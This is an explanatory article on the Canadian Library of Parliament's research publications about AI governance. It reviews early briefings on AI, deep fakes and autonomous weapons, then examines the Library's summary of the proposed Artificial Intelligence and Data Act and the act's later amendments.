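# Canada's Library of Parliament research publications on AI governance

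## What the Library of Parliament publishes and how

The Library of Parliament is the research and information service of Canada's federal Parliament. It answers questions from senators and members of the House of Commons, supplies researchers to their committees, and publishes nonpartisan papers that anyone can read. Since 2018, some have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) and how governments might regulate it. The most detailed explains the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the federal government proposed in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, Bill C-27, that Parliament never passed.

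The Library had 424 full-time employees in 2024–2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024–2025*. Its Research and Education branch, which employs the analysts who write the papers, also runs the guided tours of Parliament and the souvenir boutique. The branch spent about $24.4 million that year. The Library says it serves four groups: parliamentarians and their staff, parliamentary committees and associations, organizations that support Parliament, and the Canadian public "on behalf of Parliament." Analysts write the AI papers primarily for people who have to debate and vote on the subject, with the public as a secondary audience.

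### Mandate and impartiality

The Library has a rather limited basis in law. Under the *Parliament of Canada Act* (1985), the Speakers of the Senate and the House of Commons jointly direct the Library, with help from a joint committee of the two houses. The federal cabinet appoints a Parliamentary Librarian, who manages the Library and ranks with the head of a government department. The Speakers define staff duties by regulation, with the joint committee's agreement.

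The Act's sections on the Library cover books, paintings, salaries, stationery and a poet laureate. They do not mention research or impose a duty of impartiality. The next part of the Act makes the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyzes fiscal policy for Parliament, "independent and non-partisan," with a seven-year term and removal only for cause. The Parliamentary Librarian, by contrast, serves "during pleasure," which means the cabinet can end the appointment at any time.

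The promise of impartiality therefore comes from the Library, which prints it at the front of its papers, and from how the work is organized. At a hearing on 25 November 2024, Marcus Pistor, then head of Research and Education, told the Standing Joint Committee on the Library of Parliament that a colleague reviews each research product and an experienced manager approves it (*Evidence*, 2024). Christine Ivory, the Parliamentary Librarian, added that outside experts sometimes join the review. She also said that analysts see government records only if those records are public, which matters for papers on government bills. An analyst explaining a bill works from its text and from what ministers, departments, critics and scholars have published, without inside knowledge of the government's intentions.

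### Publications, working papers and private answers

The Library produces research in several forms, and the public sees only some of them.

| Output | What it does | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| HillNote | Briefs readers quickly on one current or emerging issue | Anyone |
| HillStudy | Treats a policy issue at length, with background and footnotes | Anyone |
| Legislative Summary | Explains a bill before Parliament, part by part | Anyone |
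| Working paper | Supports committee, legislative and association work | Parliamentarians and their staff |
| Answer to a request | Responds to one parliamentarian's question, in anything from a letter to a long paper | The person who asked |
| Committee support | Gives committees briefings and drafts of their reports | The committee; the public reads the reports that it presents |

In spring 2021, HillStudies replaced two earlier series, Background Papers and In Briefs, which can confuse anyone looking for the older AI papers. The federal catalogue record for the Library of Parliament's *HillStudies* (2021) dates the first issue to 1 April 2021. The new name took some weeks to spread, since Librarianship.ca's *Recent Library of Parliament Research Publications (May 2021)* (2021), a list for the library profession dated 17 May, still used the heading "Background Papers."

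The merger also obscured a difference in depth. The Library now presents HillStudies as "in-depth reads," but it conceived In Briefs as short briefings that might refer readers to other sources for detail. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lemelin-Bellerose, 2019), an In Brief, covers machine learning, data protection and Canada's place in the AI race in six pages, including notes. The 2019 papers are therefore less detailed than the current series name suggests.

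Publication numbers can also mislead readers about how current a study is. The first HillStudy is numbered 2008-45-E, and Hudon's *Official languages and Parliament* discusses hybrid and virtual sittings under the number 2015-131-E. Apparently a study keeps its original number when an analyst revises it, so the cover date is the better guide. According to an archived edition of the Library of Parliament's *Research Publications* page, HillNotes came out every sitting week and gave concise overviews with links to related resources and recent news, so each is best read as an account of the subject at the time it was published.

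The Library publishes Legislative Summaries as a separate series and writes them only for certain bills. *Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) is the most important one here. Three analysts in the Library's economics division finished it 26 days after the minister introduced the bill. Most of its 36 pages concern privacy law, and roughly the last seven cover AIDA. It is still the fullest analysis of AIDA that the Library has made public, and a reader who searches only the HillNotes and HillStudies will miss it. Its number, 44-1-C27-E, follows a different pattern from those in the other series and stands for 44th Parliament, first session, Bill C-27, English.

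Published papers are a small part of the Library's research work. In 2024–2025 it produced 66 research publications and 42 working papers, and completed more than 3,200 in-depth research requests. The number of publications varies considerably from year to year. The Library's *Annual Report 2021–2022* lists more than 280, in a year when staff were also preparing material for a newly elected Parliament. The Library keeps its answers to requests confidential. Dan Albas, a Conservative member, told the Standing Joint Committee on the Library of Parliament that analysts had sometimes asked for his consent before reusing part of a paper written for him, without disclosing who else wanted it.

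The Library does not release its answers to individual members, but Ivory explained that when analysts notice several requests on one theme, they may write a general working paper for all parliamentarians. Hundreds of these papers now exist. Albas found them authoritative but dull, because they leave out the legislative reforms that a member might want to propose. He suggested releasing old answers after a Parliament or two had passed, and Ivory agreed to explore the idea. For now, outsiders cannot tell how often members have asked the Library about AI or what they learned, so a gap in the published papers does not prove that parliamentarians went without advice.

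The Library's other large task is committee work. It counted 94 analysts supporting committees and parliamentary associations in 2021–2022. Analysts brief members before hearings and draft each committee report, but the members decide its conclusions and recommendations. Committee reports on AI are therefore political documents, unlike HillNotes, even though Library staff help write them.

### Conventions

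Analysts sign their papers, and the Library issues each one in English and French. The Library does not make its own recommendations in them. Where people disagree, the analyst reports who holds which view. Lemelin-Bellerose, for example, reported that some experts thought it pointless to legislate on AI so early while others wanted to begin at once, and did not pick a side. Charland and colleagues listed changes that the federal Privacy Commissioner had sought and said only that the bill "appears to address" some of them. Analysts usually keep to this practice, but Lemelin-Bellerose also wrote, without attributing the view to anyone, that automated decision-making "must be as transparent as possible."

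Readers need to take more care with a Legislative Summary, because it describes a bill as though it were already law. Charland and colleagues wrote that Bill C-27 "repeals" part of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), Canada's private-sector privacy law, and that AIDA "requires" certain things of people responsible for AI systems, but neither provision took effect. A note at the front explains that the present tense is used for clarity and that a bill has no force until Parliament passes it, but a reader who reaches page 30 from a search engine could easily mistake a failed bill for Canadian law.

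"Clause" refers to a part of the bill, and "section" to a part of an act that the bill would create. All of AIDA is therefore in clause 39 of Bill C-27, but it has its own sections 1 to 40. The summary shortens AIDA to "the AI Act," a name that most readers now associate with the European Union's law.

Analysts revise a Legislative Summary as needed when Parliament amends the bill. They put in bold only the substantive changes made since the preceding edition.

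### How a bill passes or dies

Most government bills start in the House of Commons. First reading introduces the bill, and at second reading members debate its principle and vote. A committee then hears witnesses, goes through the text clause by clause and can amend it. The House considers the committee's version at report stage and holds a final vote at third reading. The Senate takes the bill through similar steps, and both houses must agree on the same wording. Royal Assent, given on behalf of the Crown, makes the bill law, although some or all of it may come into force later.

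A bill can move through Parliament fairly quickly when the government wants it to. Bill C-8, a package of economic measures, entered the House on 15 December 2021, passed report stage on 2 May 2022 and third reading on 4 May, and received Royal Assent on 9 June, according to the *Legislative Reports* of the Canadian Parliamentary Review.

Prorogation ends a session of Parliament, while dissolution ends the Parliament itself and leads to an election. Government bills that have not become law by then die on the Order Paper, the House's official agenda, without being voted down. The House may agree to revive a bill after prorogation at the stage it had reached, but after dissolution the government has to introduce a new one.

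Dissolution and prorogation both shaped the history of AIDA. Bill C-11, an earlier privacy reform bill that did not include an AI act, died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. Bill C-27 took over its contents and added AIDA. AIDA died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, according to the unofficial AI Governance Tracker, and the general election that April ruled out reviving it.

### The Library's own use of AI

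The Library has been working out rules for its analysts' own use of AI. Staff were already exploring possible uses in 2023–2024, according to the Library of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2024*. A working group then ran a first round of tests on generative AI, which produces text or images on request. The Library's General Counsel presented the tests to parliamentary librarians in Madrid in October 2024. The tests covered reference work, writing assistance, indexing, media monitoring, visualization and data analysis, according to Genin-Charette's summary in *Exploratory testing of Generative AI tools at the Library of Parliament* (2025).

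Ivory gave the clearest public account of the rules at the November 2024 hearing. She told members that the Library was among the first legislative libraries to write AI guidelines for its employees, and that anyone who used AI for a research product had to disclose it. Most staff did not use AI for their own research because of its biases, she said, and checking for them made more work for analysts. The Library had not acquired any AI system, and would put any system through cybersecurity and legal review before acquiring it.

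Ivory was more hopeful about more routine uses, such as generating metadata to make the catalogue easier to search. Albas wanted a pilot project to help the lawyers who check federal regulations for drafting errors and mismatches between the English and French texts. Ivory replied that the Library, the Senate and the House might one day build a language model on parliamentary terminology, but were not ready.

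By August 2026 the Library had an AI Roadmap. *Balancing Efficiency and Authority* (Smith, 2026), presented at a meeting of parliamentary libraries in Seoul, outlines it. Johanna Smith had appeared beside Ivory in 2024 as head of the Library's Information and Collection branch. The Library is carrying out the roadmap with the Senate and the House of Commons through usage guidelines, staff training and pilot projects. One pilot digitizes historical documents and another streamlines trade data, and neither involves drafting policy analysis. The trade data pilot presumably helps with the Library's fact sheets on trade and investment.

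The House of Commons administration also has its own AI program. It set up a working group in April 2024 and gave members online guidance on generative AI in May 2025, according to *The AI journey of the House of Commons of Canada* (Lindia, 2025). The Library has separate guidelines, which do not appear to be public. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) keeps a collection of parliamentary AI guidelines that has an entry for the House of Commons of Canada but none for the Library.

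It is unclear whether staff must disclose AI use to readers. Ivory told members that AI use must be specified "somewhere," and later in the hearing that staff would have to tell the Library, so that the manager would know and take extra care. Telling only the manager would satisfy the second description. The absence of an AI notice on a HillNote is therefore weak evidence that its author did not use AI, and there seems to be no public count of papers written with AI assistance. Ivory's remarks are also two years old, and staff habits may have changed. This uncertainty mainly affects the briefings from 2023 onward, because the papers of 2018 to 2020 and the July 2022 summary of Bill C-27 came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

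## The first AI briefings, 2018 to 2020

The Library published its first papers on AI before the federal government had proposed any law on the subject. A HillNote appeared in June 2018, and three In Briefs dated 2019 covered AI in general, deep fakes (synthetic audio or video of real people) and autonomous weapons.

### A four-minute overview

*Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a four-minute HillNotes read by the analyst Dillan Theckedath, defined AI as the replication of human cognitive and predictive abilities by artificial means. It described machine learning as a key type of AI, in which a system improves by training on past data with little human help. Theckedath gave quantum computing its own section, reasoning that far greater processing power could speed up AI. That emphasis now looks misplaced, since the advances of the following years came on conventional chips. Theckedath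 also put AI's global impact at $7 trillion to $13 trillion by 2025, without specifying the currency or whether the figure was annual.

The most useful part for a parliamentarian was probably a list of federal laws that AI might affect. It covered seven policy areas and ranged from the *Criminal Code* and the *National Defence Act* to the *Canada Health Act* and the *Competition Act*, so members of very different committees could see that AI might affect their work. Oddly, Theckedath put the *Security of Information Act*, an official-secrets law, under privacy and left out copyright, human rights and election law. The note does not mention biased data.

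### Bias, explanations and when to legislate

Bias was a main concern of the March 2019 paper. Lemelin-Bellerose explained that machine-learning systems learn from data that often record past human decisions. If those decisions were discriminatory, the system can repeat or worsen the discrimination, although AI can also help counter human bias. Unconscious bias is much harder to fix than bias people know about. The paper's example is a prediction tool for judges that turned out to be racially biased because it drew on earlier discriminatory rulings. Lemelin-Bellerose did not name the tool or the country and gave no footnote, so a member could not have checked the story.

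The other concern was unexplained decisions. Lemelin-Bellerose wrote that decision-makers must be able to give the reasoning behind a decision, and cited the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as saying this is difficult because the algorithms are too complex to follow easily. The federal government had just announced a Directive on Automated Decision-Making for its own services, but the directive did not bind private companies.

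For the private sector, Lemelin-Bellerose compared European and Canadian privacy law. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. PIPEDA did not appear to contain any such right. The contrast was sound, but the paper made the European right look broader than it is. Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it has exceptions for contracts, legal authorization and explicit consent. The paper also mistakenly cited British Columbia's *Personal Information Protection Act*, which governs private organizations, for a rule that public bodies must keep personal data in Canada. That rule was in the province's *Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act*.

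The last part of the paper covered AI's longer-term future. Lemelin-Bellerose described the AI of 2019 as "narrow," able to solve one problem or task at a time, a description that does not fit later general-purpose models. Some experts expected AI to equal human intelligence within about 30 to 50 years, and others in a hundred years or more. Some thought it might later surpass human intelligence and evolve on its own. The footnotes cite page 298 of the OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook 2017* for all these forecasts, so they were about 18 months old when the paper appeared. The paper does not identify the experts or how many held each view.

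Lemelin-Bellerose used the forecasts to introduce a debate about whether to legislate early. Opponents argued that threatening robots were science fiction, that human-level AI was too distant to regulate, and that rules for a problem that did not yet exist could hold back innovation. Supporters replied that innovation must not come at the expense of public safety, and that a regulatory framework takes time to build. Both sides' arguments come from a March 2018 European Parliament publication, *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (pp. 4 and 22).

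The case for waiting is weaker than the paper's even-handed treatment suggests. It depends on human-level AI being far off, but the harms described earlier in the paper, such as the biased tool for judges, had already happened. Even a member who was sure human-level AI was a century away would have had reason to regulate those systems, but the paper did not make that connection.

### Deep fakes and election law

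Siekierski (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, addressed the narrower question of what Canadian law could already do about fabricated recordings. The paper starts with the 2015 federal election, when several candidates withdrew over embarrassing videos and posts, and none denied that the material was real. By 2018, a Belgian party had posted a crude fake of Donald Trump urging Belgians to leave the Paris climate agreement, and Siekierski warned that Canadian parties might face similar fakes in 2019.

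| Law | How it might apply | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Damages, an injunction or destruction of the fake | The fake must use copyrighted material |
| Defamation | Damages for a false portrayal | The victim must lose reputation |
| Privacy statutes | Protection of personal information | A fake may reveal nothing real about the victim |
| Appropriation of personality | A claim over use of a name or likeness | The offender must seek an economic advantage |
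| *Criminal Code* | Offences such as fraud, extortion, harassment and sharing intimate images | Applies only in some cases |
| *Canada Elections Act*, s. 480.1 | Impersonation of people in the electoral process | Unclear whether it covers deep fakes; exempts parody and satire |
| *Canada Elections Act*, s. 481 | Misleading publications | Exempts parody and satire |
| *Canada Elections Act*, s. 91 | False statements meant to affect a result | Covers only listed subjects, such as crimes, citizenship and education |

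Siekierski did not examine whether a fabricated picture counts as an "intimate image" under the *Criminal Code*. This is a significant omission, because the paper traces public awareness of deep fakes to synthetic pornography of celebrities.

Siekierski examined the election provisions more closely. Pablo Tseng, a lawyer, had told a House committee that the impersonation offence might well cover deep fakes. Michael Pal, an election law professor at the University of Ottawa, thought this was far from clear and expected the exception for parody to make prosecutions even harder. Yves Côté, then Commissioner of Canada Elections, objected that recent amendments had made section 91 "unnecessarily restrictive" because it would not cover a false claim that a candidate had behaved disgracefully but not criminally. Siekierski reported these doubts but concluded that the act addressed the threat proactively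 "to a certain degree."

The paper also covered measures outside the courts. A panel of five senior officials could respond to serious interference during a campaign, and a House committee wanted a code of practice requiring social media platforms to remove manipulated content. The paper's cover is dated 8 April 2019, but Siekierski described the government's response to that committee as presented on 10 April, so the Library must have finished the text a little later than the cover date.

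Parliament has since rewritten the impersonation offence through the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), which began as Bill C-25 and received Royal Assent on 18 June 2026. Pal's doubts about the old offence were well founded. It applied to people who falsely represented themselves, or someone else, as a candidate or other listed person, according to BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures*. Someone who fabricates a video of a party leader does not claim to be the leader, so the offence did not cover typical deep fakes.

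Section 480.1 of the *Canada Elections Act* (2000) now makes it an offence to create or distribute, with intent to mislead, an image or voice imitation that people are likely to mistake for the real person. It also covers recordings that falsely represent what someone said. The section protects party leaders, candidates, people seeking a nomination or party leadership, and election officials. The accused has a defence if they establish that the material was manifestly parody or satire. Bill C-25 also made it an offence to knowingly publish false statements about how to vote or how officials count votes, if the aim is to affect or disrupt an election. These offences also apply outside Canada, but prosecuting someone abroad is likely to be difficult.

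Responding to fakes quickly enough remains a problem. Siekierski's 2019 paper had quoted two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, on the danger of a fake released too late for the victim to debunk it before the vote. In the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *House of Commons Testimony*, the political scientist Chris Tenove called Bill C-25 a "security patch" and said that federal election authorities could not order the prompt removal of a fake, as their counterparts in British Columbia can. Under the act as passed, the Commissioner can ask a court for an injunction, normally on at least 48 hours' notice. Tenove also warned about chatbots that give voters wrong information, a problem the 2019 paper could hardly have anticipated. In one test during the Scottish election, 34% of AI answers contained factual errors.

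### Autonomous weapons

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Shapiro, 2019) is the longest of the four papers. Its cover date is 20 December 2019, but the opening pages mention the COVID-19 pandemic, so parliamentarians cannot have received this version before March 2020.

Shapiro defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can work without a person intervening and that chooses and attacks its own targets by following algorithms set in advance. A remotely piloted drone therefore does not qualify. Shapiro added that such a system is an advanced application of deep learning, in which a machine creates its own algorithms from large amounts of data. This claim is hard to reconcile with the definition or with the paper's own examples. The Harpy, an Israeli drone designed well before the deep-learning era, circles over an area and attacks enemy radar without human help, so it appears to meet the definition.

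The paper better explains why governments disagree about whether these weapons exist. The American definition requires only that a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The British definition requires a machine that understands "higher-level intent," and the French one requires a machine that can act beyond the limits its operators set. Britain and France could therefore maintain that these weapons did not exist yet, even if they bought or sold missiles that choose their own targets.

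Shapiro grouped the possible benefits of autonomous weapons as operational, economic and human. The weapons could react faster than people and operate in places with poor communications, such as the Arctic. They could spare pilots' lives, and would not attack out of fear or revenge. The economic case relied partly on a weak comparison, from a 2013 news article, between the US$850,000 annual cost of equipping and maintaining a soldier in Afghanistan and the US$230,000 cost of a small armed robot.

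The first concerns were about peace and stability. A government that risks no pilots may be more willing to strike first, and autonomous weapons might threaten the nuclear forces on which deterrence depends. Terrorist groups could also acquire cheaper systems. Human Rights Watch argued that a machine cannot act on the "principles of humanity" that international law invokes, and it was unclear who would be responsible if a drone destroyed a civilian building. Shapiro saw no reason to expect autonomous weapons to fail more often than others, but thought they would fail differently. A soldier who fires on friendly forces may notice and stop, but a faulty system will probably repeat the mistake until someone destroys or reprograms it.

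Canada's position was changing as Shapiro wrote. In May 2018 the government had called a ban "premature, given that the technology does not currently exist." In November 2019 Canada told a meeting in Geneva that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms, was the appropriate forum for discussing the issue (Canada 2019). A month later the Prime Minister instructed the foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. Shapiro described this as Canadian support for a ban, but noted that Canada had issued no formal statement saying so and was not among the 29 governments that campaigners counted as favouring one.

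Seven years after the "premature" remark, Canada's public position was still vague. In its *Statement by Canada* (2025), Global Affairs Canada told the United Nations that all weapons, including autonomous ones, must comply with international humanitarian law. In a working paper a month later, Canada (2025) called for "meaningful human control where it is required" to uphold that law. Neither document called for a ban. The military's own rule is firmer. Its AI strategy requires a human in the loop for any application involving lethal force, according to Reevely (2026) in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots*.

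In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Martin called this approach "studied ambiguity," because Canada had endorsed a ban in words but avoided concrete support for negotiating binding obligations. By March 2026, more than 70 states wanted negotiations based on a draft text that, in Martin's view, closely matched Canada's stated principles. Campaigners had also broadened their goal, so the 130 countries that Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted in favour of a binding instrument to regulate autonomous weapons cannot be compared directly with the 29 that had wanted an outright ban.

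The talks did not produce a treaty. In November 2026 governments agreed to continue them for two more years without committing to binding rules, according to the Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Canada was not among the seven countries that had proposed opening negotiations.

### Secondary sources and unnamed experts

The four analysts relied heavily on other people's summaries, which is reasonable for a short introduction but made them dependent on a few documents. Theckedath recommended a March 2018 primer from the Brookfield Institute, a Canadian policy institute, and Lemelin-Bellerose relied on the same primer and three other institutional reports. Shapiro referred readers to Lemelin-Bellerose for general information about AI in the only footnote to the doubtful claim about deep learning. Siekierski took the list of non-election remedies from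 one law firm article that Tseng had co-written, and quoted Tseng again on election law. Siekierski did acknowledge that there was little to use, since the closest Canadian equivalents to the American legal research were three brief articles by law firms.

The papers differ more in how they handled disagreement. Siekierski and Shapiro usually named the people they cited, so readers could look up those people's credentials and see exactly where they differed. A member who read Pal's objection in 2019 could have asked the government to fix the impersonation offence seven years before Parliament fixed it. Lemelin-Bellerose referred to "some experts" and "other experts", which is impartial but does not show whether opinion was evenly divided or whether either side had better evidence. A member would have had to open the OECD and European Parliament documents to find out.

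## The 2022 summary of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Library's analysts had no federal AI bill to explain between 2018 and 2020. By July 2022 there was one, and section 2.5 of Charland and colleagues' summary of Bill C-27 explains AIDA's provisions to parliamentarians in order, with little commentary. AIDA's last section let the federal cabinet decide when each provision would take effect.

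### Scope, definitions and duties

Charland and colleagues described AIDA as limited to the private sector and to international and interprovincial trade. It excluded federal government institutions and products, services and activities under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. Cabinet could exempt other federal or provincial departments and agencies by regulation.

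The duties depended on the definition of a "regulated activity," which covered two kinds of activity. The first was processing data about human activities, or making that data available, in order to design, develop or use an AI system. The second was designing or developing an AI system, making it available, or managing its operations.

AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Biased output meant content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that treated someone adversely, without justification, on a ground prohibited by the *Canadian Human Rights Act*, such as race or sex. Output did not count as biased if it was intended to reduce a group's disadvantages and did so.

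| Section | Who had the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Anyone using anonymized data in a regulated activity | Set measures for anonymizing, using and managing the data |
| 7 | The person responsible for an AI system | Assess whether it is a high-impact system |
| 8 | The person responsible for a high-impact system | Identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output |
| 9 | The person responsible for a high-impact system | Monitor compliance with those measures and their effectiveness |
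| 10 | Anyone carrying out a regulated activity | Keep general records of the measures and of the reasons for the section 7 assessment |
| 11 | Anyone who makes a high-impact system available or manages its operation | Publish a plain-language description of it online |
| 12 | The person responsible for a high-impact system | Notify the minister as soon as feasible of actual or likely material harm |

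### Orders, the Commissioner and penalties

The minister could order a company to hand over records, undergo an audit, fix problems found in the audit, publish information or stop using a dangerous system. The minister could also designate a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and delegate any of these powers to that person, but not the power to make regulations.

AIDA allowed either administrative monetary penalties or prosecution for breaches of the duties in Part 1. The penalties were meant to encourage compliance, and cabinet would set up the scheme by regulation. The government could not use both sanctions for the same act. A company could defend itself by proving that it had exercised due diligence.

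Part 2 created three more serious general offences. The first was possessing personal information for use in an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from a crime. The second was releasing a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm to someone or substantial damage to their property, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm or damage then occurred. The third was releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, if that loss followed. Individuals convicted of a general offence could go to prison for up to five years less a day, whereas breaches of the Part 1 duties led only to fines.

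### A hiring tool under AIDA

Suppose a company in Ontario develops software that ranks job applicants and sells it to employers in Alberta and Nova Scotia. Selling across provincial lines makes this a regulated activity, so the company has to decide whether its tool is a high-impact system. It could not have decided this in July 2022, because the criteria were left to later regulations. Assume those regulations covered hiring.

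The company then has to look for ways the tool could cause harm or produce biased output, such as scoring women lower because a client's past hires were mostly men. It has to reduce those risks, check that its measures work and keep records. It also has to publish a description of how employers should use the tool, what recommendations the tool makes and what the company has done about the risks. A company that decided its tool was not high-impact would still have to record its reasons, which the minister could examine if the decision seemed self-serving.

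If the company discovered that its tool was discriminating, it might still not know whether it had to tell the minister, because section 12 refers to material harm, not biased output. An applicant who loses a job because of a biased ranking may have suffered an economic loss, which counts as harm, but whether the loss was material would depend on regulations.

If complaints reach the minister anyway, the minister can demand the records. If the records suggest that the company never monitored its mitigation measures, the minister would have reasonable grounds to order an audit, which the company would pay for whether it or an independent auditor did the work. The minister could then order changes based on the audit report. The minister could order the company to withdraw the tool only if there were a serious risk of imminent harm, which may be hard to show for hiring software. Once the minister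 files an order in the Federal Court, it is enforceable as an order of that court.

The rejected applicants have no formal role, because AIDA gave individuals no right to complain, sue or receive an explanation. The privacy part of Bill C-27 did include a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but among job applicants it apparently covered only those applying to federally regulated employers, such as banks.

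The maximum fines depend on the company's global revenues in the year before sentencing. These are the limits on indictment, the procedure for more serious prosecutions:

| Offence | Revenues of $200 million | Revenues of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of duties: greater of $10 million and 3% | $10 million (3% is only $6 million) | $30 million |
| General offences: greater of $25 million and 5% | $25 million (5% is only $10 million) | $50 million |

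The fixed amounts make the limits proportionally higher for smaller companies. For the company with revenues of $200 million, the maximum is 5% of revenue for breach of duties and 12.5% for a general offence. The percentages set the limit only when revenues exceed about $333 million for breach of duties and $500 million for general offences. On summary conviction, a simpler procedure, the limit for breach of duties would be $5 million for the smaller company and $20 million for the larger one.

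### What the analysts flagged and left out

Charland and colleagues made few analytical remarks about AIDA, but they identified some gaps. The bill did not define "serious harm," although one of its purposes was to prohibit conduct that might cause it. Nor did it define "material harm," which triggered the duty to notify. They also showed how much would depend on regulations, including the criteria for high-impact systems, the qualifications of auditors and the size of administrative penalties. Although the analysts did not say so, a careful reader could have inferred that Parliament was voting on a framework whose main category, high-impact systems, was still undefined.

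On page 5, at the end of a passage about privacy, the 2022 summary compared AIDA with the European Union's proposed AI law. The European proposal banned systems that posed an unacceptable risk and imposed requirements on high-risk ones. According to the summary, the Canadian government also "appears to have chosen a risk-based approach". This is correct but makes the two sound more alike than they were, since AIDA did not ban any category of system. A member of Parliament quoted a legal analysis, reproduced on openparliament.ca, that called AIDA far less prescriptive than the EU act.

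The most serious omission is where the Commissioner would work. The bill made the Commissioner an official of the minister's own department, by default the industry department, but Charland and colleagues wrote only "a senior official." Members needed the contrast that the law firm Blakes drew between the Privacy Commissioner, who is an independent agent of Parliament, and the AI Commissioner, who would work inside the ministry with powers delegated by the minister. The same minister would have been responsible for both promoting the AI industry and policing it. The Library could have stated where the Commissioner would work without breaching its impartiality.

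Section 2.5 also omits the bill's definition of an AI system. As quoted by the law firm AHBL, the definition covered technology that processes "data related to human activities" at least partly autonomously, using machine learning or another technique, to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. A system that worked only with weather data might have fallen outside it. The section does not discuss the consequences of defining harm solely in terms of individuals. That definition excluded damage to communities, elections or the environment unless a particular person also suffered.

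### Checking the summary against the bill

Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, set out AIDA's original text together with later changes. Judged against that text, the summary is mostly reliable. All the fines and prison terms are right, as is the long definition of biased output. But it has several errors and loose paraphrases:

- **Who is responsible.** Charland and colleagues described the person responsible for a system as whoever designs it, develops it or makes it available. The bill added anyone who manages its operation. This matters in the hiring example, because an employer that ran the tool in the course of interprovincial trade could have had its own duties to mitigate risks and notify the minister.
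- **Stolen data.** The general offence covered anyone who "possesses" or "uses" the personal information. The summary mentions only possession.
- **Access to records.** The minister could demand the basic records at any time, but needed reasonable grounds to suspect harm or biased output before demanding additional records about a high-impact system. The summary merges the two powers.
- **Administrative penalties.** The overview at the front of the summary calls these penalties "significant," but the bill set no amounts.
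- **Scope.** The limit to international and interprovincial trade came from Part 1. The general offences in Part 2 applied to "every person," so the summary describes AIDA's reach too narrowly.

The summary's omission about managing a system's operation is the most likely to have misled a member of Parliament, because constituents were more likely to run businesses that used AI than ones that built it.

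### The amendments of November 2023

The House approved Bill C-27 at second reading on 24 April 2023, in votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*. The industry committee began hearings that September. On 28 November, after ten meetings on the bill, the committee received a letter from the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, with the full text of proposed amendments to AIDA. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, explained the proposed changes in an accompanying guide.

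The largest change was to the meaning of "high-impact system." A schedule to the act would list seven classes of use, and a system would qualify if at least one of its intended uses fell into a class:

1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal;
2. decisions about whether to provide services to individuals, at what cost and in what order;
3. the use of biometric information to identify people without their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
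4. moderating and ranking content on online platforms;
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices that Health Canada already regulated;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
7. helping police and other peace officers do their work.

The first item would have settled the hiring company's question. Cabinet could still have added, changed or removed classes by regulation, after considering their effects on human rights, the economy and society.

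The amendments also covered general-purpose systems, which AIDA as introduced did not mention. These systems are designed for use in many fields, including ones their developers did not foresee. Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess and mitigate its risks, test the mitigation measures, include features for human oversight and make "best efforts" to ensure people could identify its output as AI-generated. An outside assessor would have had to check compliance. The amendments did not require an outside assessment for high-impact systems, so the hiring company would not have needed one.

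Duties would also vary along the supply chain. A company supplying a machine learning model for the hiring tool would have to manage its data, reduce the risk of bias and provide a document describing the model, called a model card. The seller of the tool would assess its effects, test its safeguards and write a manual. Whoever managed the tool's operations would have to arrange human oversight, let users give feedback and respond to incidents. These separate roles would have replaced the single "person responsible" whom Charland and colleagues had described incompletely.

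Operators would no longer have had to report material harm. Instead, they would have had to investigate suspected serious harm, suspend the system if they confirmed it, and report to the Commissioner. The analysts had flagged both "material harm" and "serious harm" as undefined, and this change would have made the meaning of "serious harm" more important. The department's guide gave death and bodily harm as examples. On that reading, a company whose tool unfairly rejected thousands of applicants might not have had to report it.

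The maximum fines stayed the same, so the summary would still have been accurate on them, but most of its account of sections 5 to 15 would have needed rewriting.

### Criticism and the government's replies

The most common complaint was that AIDA had too little in it. Thompson (2023), in *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*, wrote that the bill "lacks substance." The Government of Canada had tried to reassure critics in March 2023 with its *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, which presented AIDA as the first step towards a new regulatory system. Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, called it a "marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms. The department largely conceded the point in its November amendments, acknowledging many calls for clarity about which systems were high-impact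 and adding a list to the bill. But the amended duties still referred constantly to future regulations, so companies would have known whether AIDA covered them well before they knew exactly what it required.

Critics also objected to the minister's powers, and the department recorded their concern that enforcing AIDA could conflict with its own economic development work. The department proposed giving the Commissioner the power to conduct audits, enter business premises and test AI systems. The minister could have asked for an audit, but the Commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds. This would have given the Commissioner some independence in investigations. However, the Commissioner would have stayed in the department, and only the minister could have ordered a company to fix a problem or withdraw a system. If nobody held the post, the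 minister would have exercised its powers.

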